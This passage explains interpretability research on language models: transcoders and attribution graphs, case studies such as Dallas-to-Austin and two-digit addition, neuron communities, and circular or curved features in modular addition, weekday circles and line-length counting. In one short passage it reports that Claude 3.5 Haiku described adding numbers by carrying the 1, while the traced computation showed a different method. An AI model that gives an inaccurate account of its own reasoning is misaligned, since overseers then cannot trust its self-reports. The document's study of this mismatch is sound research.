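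Suppose a single neuron between the two features computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$, where $u$ is the activation of the Polish-surname feature and $v$ is that of another feature. When $u = 2$, raising $u$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 if $v = 0$ but has no effect if $v = 3$. The strength of the connection therefore depends on the input, and an average over many inputs does not show when the connection matters.

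A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. This is almost the same recipe as for a sparse autoencoder, except that an autoencoder has to reproduce its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d$, which writes to it. At the same token position, feature $i$ in an earlier layer directly contributes

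$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the sum that determines the activation of feature $j$ in a later layer. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, much like the weight between two neurons in the curve circuit.

A researcher can use these fixed weights to interpret a feature before seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to certain European surnames. They also ran a blind comparison of random features from one layer of Pythia-410M, and judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable. The sample is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but they do not seem to be harder.

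Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from all the features up to that layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. This makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

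### Building a graph for one prompt

The first step is to run the model with the transcoder's output in place of each MLP layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues call this modified model the replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers, but small errors in one layer affect the next, so its predictions often differ from the original model's.

The researchers then adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values on that prompt. The adapted model's output then matches the original model's exactly.

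The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. If the transcoder output only zeros, the error nodes would supply everything and the match would still be perfect. A better measure is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through features, rather than from error nodes. In one comparison, this share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder and 37% for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features.

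With everything else frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is the one that turns a feature's summed input into its activation. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from its decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

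Here is one edge with invented numbers, in a stream with two dimensions. A "Dallas" feature in layer 3 has activation 4. Its decoder vectors are $(0.6, 0.1)$ for layer 3 and $(0.2, 0.1)$ for layer 4. A "Texas" feature reads the stream at layer 5 with the encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$. If both features are at the same token and the scaling factor is 1, then

$$w = \big[(0.6, 0.1) + (0.2, 0.1)\big] \cdot (1, 0.5) = 0.9, \qquad A = 4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$$

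If the Texas feature were at a later token, and the only path to it were a layer-5 head that gave "Dallas" half its attention and copied vectors unchanged, the edge weight would be 1.8.

Suppose the Texas feature's incoming edges are 3.6 from the Dallas feature, 1.0 from a "state" feature and −0.4 from an error node, which add up to 4.2. The transcoder's features use a JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 1, the Texas feature's activation is 4.2. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would be 0.6, so the activation would be zero. Removing the Dallas feature would thus lower the Texas feature's activation by 4.2, although the edge between them is only 3.6.

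A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. Because the influence calculation ignores the signs of the connections, two strong paths that cancel each other out both count as influential.

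Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the last step is to group them by hand into supernodes. For example, when the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. The published diagrams therefore depend on human judgement. They also leave out parts that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

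### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues' graph shows two routes to this answer. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". There are also direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link between the two cities.

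The researchers tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

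Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence for the two-step route by swapping features. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so later layers must be able to use the intermediate step. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. The experiment does not show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute to the normal answer.

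### Adding 36 and 59

To see what each addition feature does, the researchers plotted its activation on 10,000 prompts covering all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway uses the numbers' approximate sizes to produce an estimate near 92. In another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95.

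The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why some such intermediate step is necessary. Before its nonlinearity, a feature that receives both numbers separately computes a sum of the form $f(x) + g(y) + c$. If $h(x, y)$ is this sum, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

since both sides contain the same terms. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

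Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the approximate one mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91. These results are better evidence for two pathways than for any exact account of the wrong answers. If the model added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second answer would then end in 2, since 6 + 6 is 12.

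The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary arithmetic, for example in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 dates from 1995 because a volume's year is its number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a stable function, because they had identified it on a different kind of prompt.

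When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The graph for its answer showed the same two pathways as before, so the description did not match the computation.

The team also mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text. At first they took the feature for 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed it. They could correct this only because they could check every addition problem. A label such as "harmful request" has no complete set of examples to check it against.

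### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention changed the final word only when applied at the line break, not at later words. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

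In another test, the researchers inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. One line they present as a success ends in "hare" after they inserted "rabbit", so the features may carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the dictionary may lack the right features.

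### Where the method fails

These cases are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic described the method to the public as a microscope that shows part of what happens when Claude responds.

Without error nodes, the best replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly, as well as easy ones that it predicted with more than 80% confidence. Haiku's dictionary had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's dictionary.

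Error nodes cannot be traced back further. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but it does not explain why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. Elhage and colleagues had explained this step in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a regression on such prompts. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "(B)" without showing how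 the model identified 1945 as correct.

The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why these features are off. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin, but this method works only if one already suspects which features are missing.

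Finally, each graph describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none because the dictionary had more specific features instead of a single general one. Two prompts can therefore have different graphs even if the model handles them in the same way.

The fixed weights between features ought to help here, since they don't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers reduced this interference by giving more importance to pairs that are often active together. This also hides real inhibition, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one that reliably suppresses it. The weights were easiest to interpret when the researchers looked only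 at features active on addition problems.

### Same output, different mechanism

A more basic objection is that a substitute can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original's. For example, suppose an MLP layer outputs $2u$, where $u$ and $v$ are two properties of the text that always have the same value in the training data. A transcoder that computes $2v$ makes no errors on that data and needs no error node, but its graph would show an edge from $v$, which the real layer does not use. The mistake shows up only when someone changes $u$ or $v$ separately.

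Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give a possible example. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for the Copenhagen prompt shows Copenhagen features activating Denmark features, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this loop. If the model does contain the loop, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read because it leaves out part of what the model does. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that learned features only approximate the model and leave errors nobody can interpret.

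The transcoder has less freedom than the objection implies, because training requires it to match the output of every MLP layer on varied text. This rules out many shortcuts that would match only the final prediction. The researchers also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers the discrepancies grew, and the size of the effects became especially unreliable. A link between features a few layers apart is therefore more reliable than a long chain of links.

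The interventions in the case studies are also a weaker test of the graphs than they seem. To suppress a feature that writes to many layers, the researchers fix its effect over a range of layers, which guarantees some agreement with the graph within that range. They also tend to report the range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, so the Sacramento swap is more convincing than the changes in intermediate features.

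### Extending the method to attention and grouping

The formula for attention suggests a way to explain the patterns that the graphs freeze. A head's attention score depends on the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of feature directions $d$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left( d_i^T\, W_{QK}\, d_j \right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features at the current position and $j$ over those at the earlier one. In the Aunt Sally example, the largest term should pair "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues proposed this extension but warned about the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each position, a single head could have about 55,000. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, in which case the pairs for one head would be misleading. They suggested training sparse replacements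 for attention layers as well.

The open-source package *circuit-tracer* lets people use the original method on other models that have trained transcoders. It builds the graphs, displays them for annotation, and lets users change features to test them. To group related features, Ameisen and colleagues suggested nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries, which might contain both a general "say during" feature and its specific variants. Another approach is to group units by how often they matter together, and researchers have since done this with neurons on a large scale.

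### Neurons as the nodes

Arora and colleagues question whether circuits need learned features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look like a poor choice, but they say those comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. They repeated Marks and colleagues' verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which may partly explain why neurons did so much worse than dictionary features in the earlier study.

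Gradient-based patching can be inaccurate in deep models, so Arora and colleagues scored neurons with a method called RelP, which closed the remaining gap. Like an attribution graph, RelP freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, so that the gradient passes through a linear model. A neuron's score is its change in activation between two prompts multiplied by this gradient. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the choice of verb almost perfectly in the original model, and removing them almost eliminated it. This circuit performed as well as one made of autoencoder features, even though the feature circuit could include the autoencoders' error terms as nodes.

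They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. So, at least in this model, the intermediate step is visible without a transcoder. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But RelP also freezes attention, so using neurons as nodes does not explain why a head attends where it does.

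Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons. They set weak neuron activations to zero throughout the model and found that transcoders did better on every measure, including how interpretable the units were. The two results are compatible, because Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind one grammatical choice, while Ameisen and colleagues used varied text. A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because someone has to work out what each of the 200 neurons does, and researchers disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning.

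In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour first (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). Most of the team works at Goodfire, the company behind the essay on the cat-and-car neuron. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and recorded the five most important neurons in each layer for each prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

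To test a community, they selected some or all of its layers and set neurons there to zero. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially. Keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers had to preserve the prediction. Removing both the community and those other neurons also had to change the prediction, since otherwise the prediction would not depend on the selected layers. They always kept a few neurons that ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

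One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without them, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Those six, plus four of the neurons that always stay, can replace all 86,016 neurons in their layers on most such prompts. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others compensate. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron destroyed the prediction.

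Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, where a prompt counts if a community accounts for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers. The share falls to 3.3% if a community has to cover twelve layers. Some of these passes are due to chance. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities in a smaller run, the shuffled groups passed on about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

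Most of the findings are fairly simple. Common phrases such as "each other" account for 42.3% of the classified communities, while retrieving facts and computing account for 3.7%. The true share of behaviours that depend on few neurons could be higher, since the search can miss groups and its results depend on the training prompts. The search also examines only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find a plan like the one for "rabbit", where neurons at the line break affect a word several tokens later.

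## Features that form circles and curves

Most of the features described so far are neurons or directions, so the activation of each is a single number. Some properties, such as the day of the week, do not fit on a single scale, because a scale from Monday to Sunday puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends. Networks can represent such a property as a circle or a curve, which takes up two or more dimensions. One of the most completely understood circuits, in a small transformer that learned to add, uses circles.

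### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

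Each number is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The trained model still represents numbers as angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the embedding stores the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and subtracting 113 from the sum leaves its point on the circle unchanged.

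The model has the coordinates of the points rather than the angles themselves, so it needs two identities from trigonometry (leaving out the subscript of $w$):

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these products approximately. The output weights then score every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

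For a given $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so this step is a weighted sum of two numbers the model has already computed. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With a modulus of 5 and $k = 1$, each number is 72 degrees further round than the last. To add 3 and 4, the model starts with the points $(-0.81, -0.59)$ and $(0.31, -0.95)$. The identities give

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$$
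$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.59)(0.31) + (-0.81)(-0.95) = 0.59$$

This point is at 144 degrees, the position of 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the model outputs 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

One frequency is not enough for a modulus of 113, because at any frequency some wrong answers are only 3.2 degrees from the right one and score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 14, these are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answers are almost opposite the right one and score −0.99. The model adds up the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and the answers that are off by 8 would each total only 1.4.

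### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six frequencies were appreciably large, and later parts of the model used five of them. The matrix that connects the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of these five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these ten directions, multiples of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ account for 93–98% of the variance of the neurons' activations.

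Ablation supports the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the model much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%.

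This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any circuit in a language model, partly because the model has only one task and the researchers could test every possible input. The evidence for how the neurons multiply is weaker, because the formulas describe each neuron's output as a function of $a$ and $b$ but not how a ReLU, which cannot multiply, produces that output.

Knowing the algorithm also let the team track how it developed. They removed the key frequencies from partly trained versions of the model and measured how much worse each version did on the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies did steadily more damage, although the intact model's loss hardly changed on either training or unseen pairs. The circuit was forming long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the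 memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network could produce a different algorithm. They call the one above the Clock. It depends on attention, which multiplies values by attention weights that themselves depend on the input. They then trained networks in which every head always spreads its attention evenly, using a modulus of 59. These networks can only average the two points before the MLP layer:

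$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right) \left( \cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} \right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both equal 4. The average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the average for 8 and 8 lies at 8, directly opposite. Doubling the angle brings both averages to the direction of 4, since twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16. A ReLU network can double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

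The lines divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza. Its logits are

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other. For example, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network handles these pairs by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% with three.

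The factor also implies that the model's confidence should depend on the difference between the two numbers, and in the network with even attention it did. For each circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. In the network with standard attention, the logits depended much less on the difference.

As the researchers gradually changed the mix of standard and even attention, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other, and wider networks needed more standard attention to learn the Clock algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had embeddings that formed clean circles. Others had lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

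These results count against the 2020 hope that similar networks form the same circuits, but others dispute them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and examined the sums that enter the neurons' ReLUs. In both networks, a typical neuron at frequency $k$ receives approximately

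$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi) = \cos\varphi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

where $\varphi$ is a constant that differs between neurons. The right-hand side depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the sum of their two points, so the Clock network's neurons also start from the Pizza's average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. At frequency 15 and modulus 59, numbers about 4 apart look alike, and combining several frequencies tells them apart.

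The two sides are comparing different stages. The shared disc describes the neurons' inputs, while Zhong and colleagues measured patterns in the logits, which do differ between the two networks. Whether the networks run one algorithm or two depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. The equation above assumes circular embeddings, so it probably does not cover the networks that had none. Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step by listing the MLP layer's output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain how the neurons perform that step.

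### Circles for days and months

A network that only ever adds may be a special case, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for similar structures in language models. They define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to each input on which it is active. Any bundle of ordinary features fits this definition, so they add a condition. A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates split into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, whose distribution has one of these forms:

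$$p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\, p(\mathbf{b})$$
$$p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = w\, p_1(\mathbf{a})\, \delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\, p_2(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b})$$

In the first case, the groups are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. In the second, $\mathbf{b}$ is zero (denoted by $\delta$) on a share $w$ of the inputs, and the two parts of the distribution do not overlap. An example would be a set of dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift produces either form.

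Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are dependent, and they remain so however the axes are rotated. No straight line passes through more than two of the seven points, so most of the circle cannot be reduced to one dimension. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how much information one coordinate gives about the other, under the rotation that minimizes this, and what share of the points fits into a narrow band.

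*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* searched for circles in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from building a circle out of two entries that are always active together. Instead, the dictionary tends to learn many entries with similar directions, each covering part of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped entries by similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 Small, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups on the combined score. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months. They could interpret few other groups, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

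To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. At the token for the starting day, the researchers replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the activation's components outside the circle's plane to their average values. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

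The circle therefore contains nearly all the information these layers use about the starting day. The researchers fitted the plane to the names of the days rather than to the effect of the intervention, so the objection about dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised applies less here. But the experiment does not show how the model adds the two days. Having a circle also does not mean that a model can do arithmetic with it. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

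In Mistral, the plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. It was also more robust, since a plane from layer 8 still changed the answers when applied two layers earlier, where the fitted plane had almost no effect.

### Counting the characters in a line

Text in emails and source code often has a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, but its input tokens don't include their lengths. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop. The space, word and full stop need ten characters, so the model should start a new line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

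The study began with an attribution graph, which contained features that fire at certain positions in a line of text. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The study found ten such features, which together cover the whole range of positions, much as the curve neurons of InceptionV1 cover different orientations. Features for later positions cover wider ranges.

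The team then averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space that captures 95% of their variance. The ten features approximate the curve piece by piece. At most counts two are active, and their relative strengths place the model's estimate between them. A probe along a single direction also predicted the count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but it would not have revealed the curve on its own.

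Removing the six dimensions harmed Haiku's predictions mainly where a line should end. In the "aluminum" example, the team replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether Haiku started a new line, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

The curve helps the model compare the character count $i$ with the line width $k$, which it stores at the previous line break. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other. On a simple circle with an angle of $\theta$ per character, a head that rotates by five characters computes the score

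$$\cos(\theta(k - i - 5))$$

which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. This is the same identity that scores the answers in modular addition. If the model stored both numbers along single directions, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which only grows and cannot pick out a particular difference.

A simple circle would not be precise enough, however, because at 2 degrees per character, the score with 25 characters left is still $\cos 40° = 0.77$. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so nearby counts point in more clearly different directions. As a side effect, when two counts move apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found this same rippling pattern in a simulation of points packed onto a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its neighbours and repels the rest.

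Haiku also uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of several heads separates the two. Near its end, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary through the sum of these representations divides words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a place where the line should end above a place where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

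Many attention heads together produce the count. Those in the first layer mainly count the tokens since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. One of the heads involved sometimes attends to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into ordinary text, the head attended to it and Haiku became much less likely to predict the line break. The researchers could predict this mistake because they knew which heads count. Other code-like symbols also caused the mistake, while most pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

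Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten features and the curve to be two valid descriptions of the same thing, but they argue that using features alone carries a "complexity tax" because it makes the computation look needlessly complicated. But they had failed to find the mechanism with probes and patching before they looked at the features. Features from dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve with very similar ranges, although some features also split by line width. Their account leaves out several steps, including how Haiku estimates the line width from several earlier lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models, and reports that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss their role in counting.

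### What "linear" means

In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that features correspond to directions. This still holds for each point on the circles and curves. For example, Tuesday has a direction that a probe can find. But the directions for the seven days of the week do not work as separate units, because later layers use a day's position on the circle. A list of the seven directions leaves out the order of the days, such as Tuesday coming between Monday and Wednesday.

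Circuits change too. The 2020 formula for the connection between two directions, $n_1 W n_2^T$, gives one number. If each feature has two dimensions, $n_1$ and $n_2$ have two rows each, and the result is a small matrix such as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Taken separately, the entries are one excitation, one inhibition and two missing connections. Together they rotate a circle by a quarter turn.

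Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's July 2024 update, writing that *Toy Models of Superposition* had confused two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He reserves "linear representation" for the second, which means that the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors and that a feature's intensity changes only the length of its vector. A weekday circle can meet both conditions. The angle indicates the day, the distance from zero indicates how strongly the feature is active, and the model can add a separate vector for, say, the city.

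Olah thinks researchers could adapt most existing methods if the first claim were false, but would have to rework much of the field, including its understanding of weights, if the second were false. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction and agree that their circles are linear in the second sense. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the word "linear", but a network could still violate the weaker definition, for example by using the length of a vector to represent a second property. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues reported nonlinear representations in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

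The distinction between one multi-dimensional feature and several ordinary features that occur together is also unclear. Olah suggests that continuity is a sign of a single multi-dimensional feature. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is probably representing more than seven separate days. Engels and colleagues similarly found that in Mistral, "very late on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Tuesday, and "very early" moved it towards Sunday. Olah is not confident that any of his definitions will last.

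### Searching for subspaces and curves

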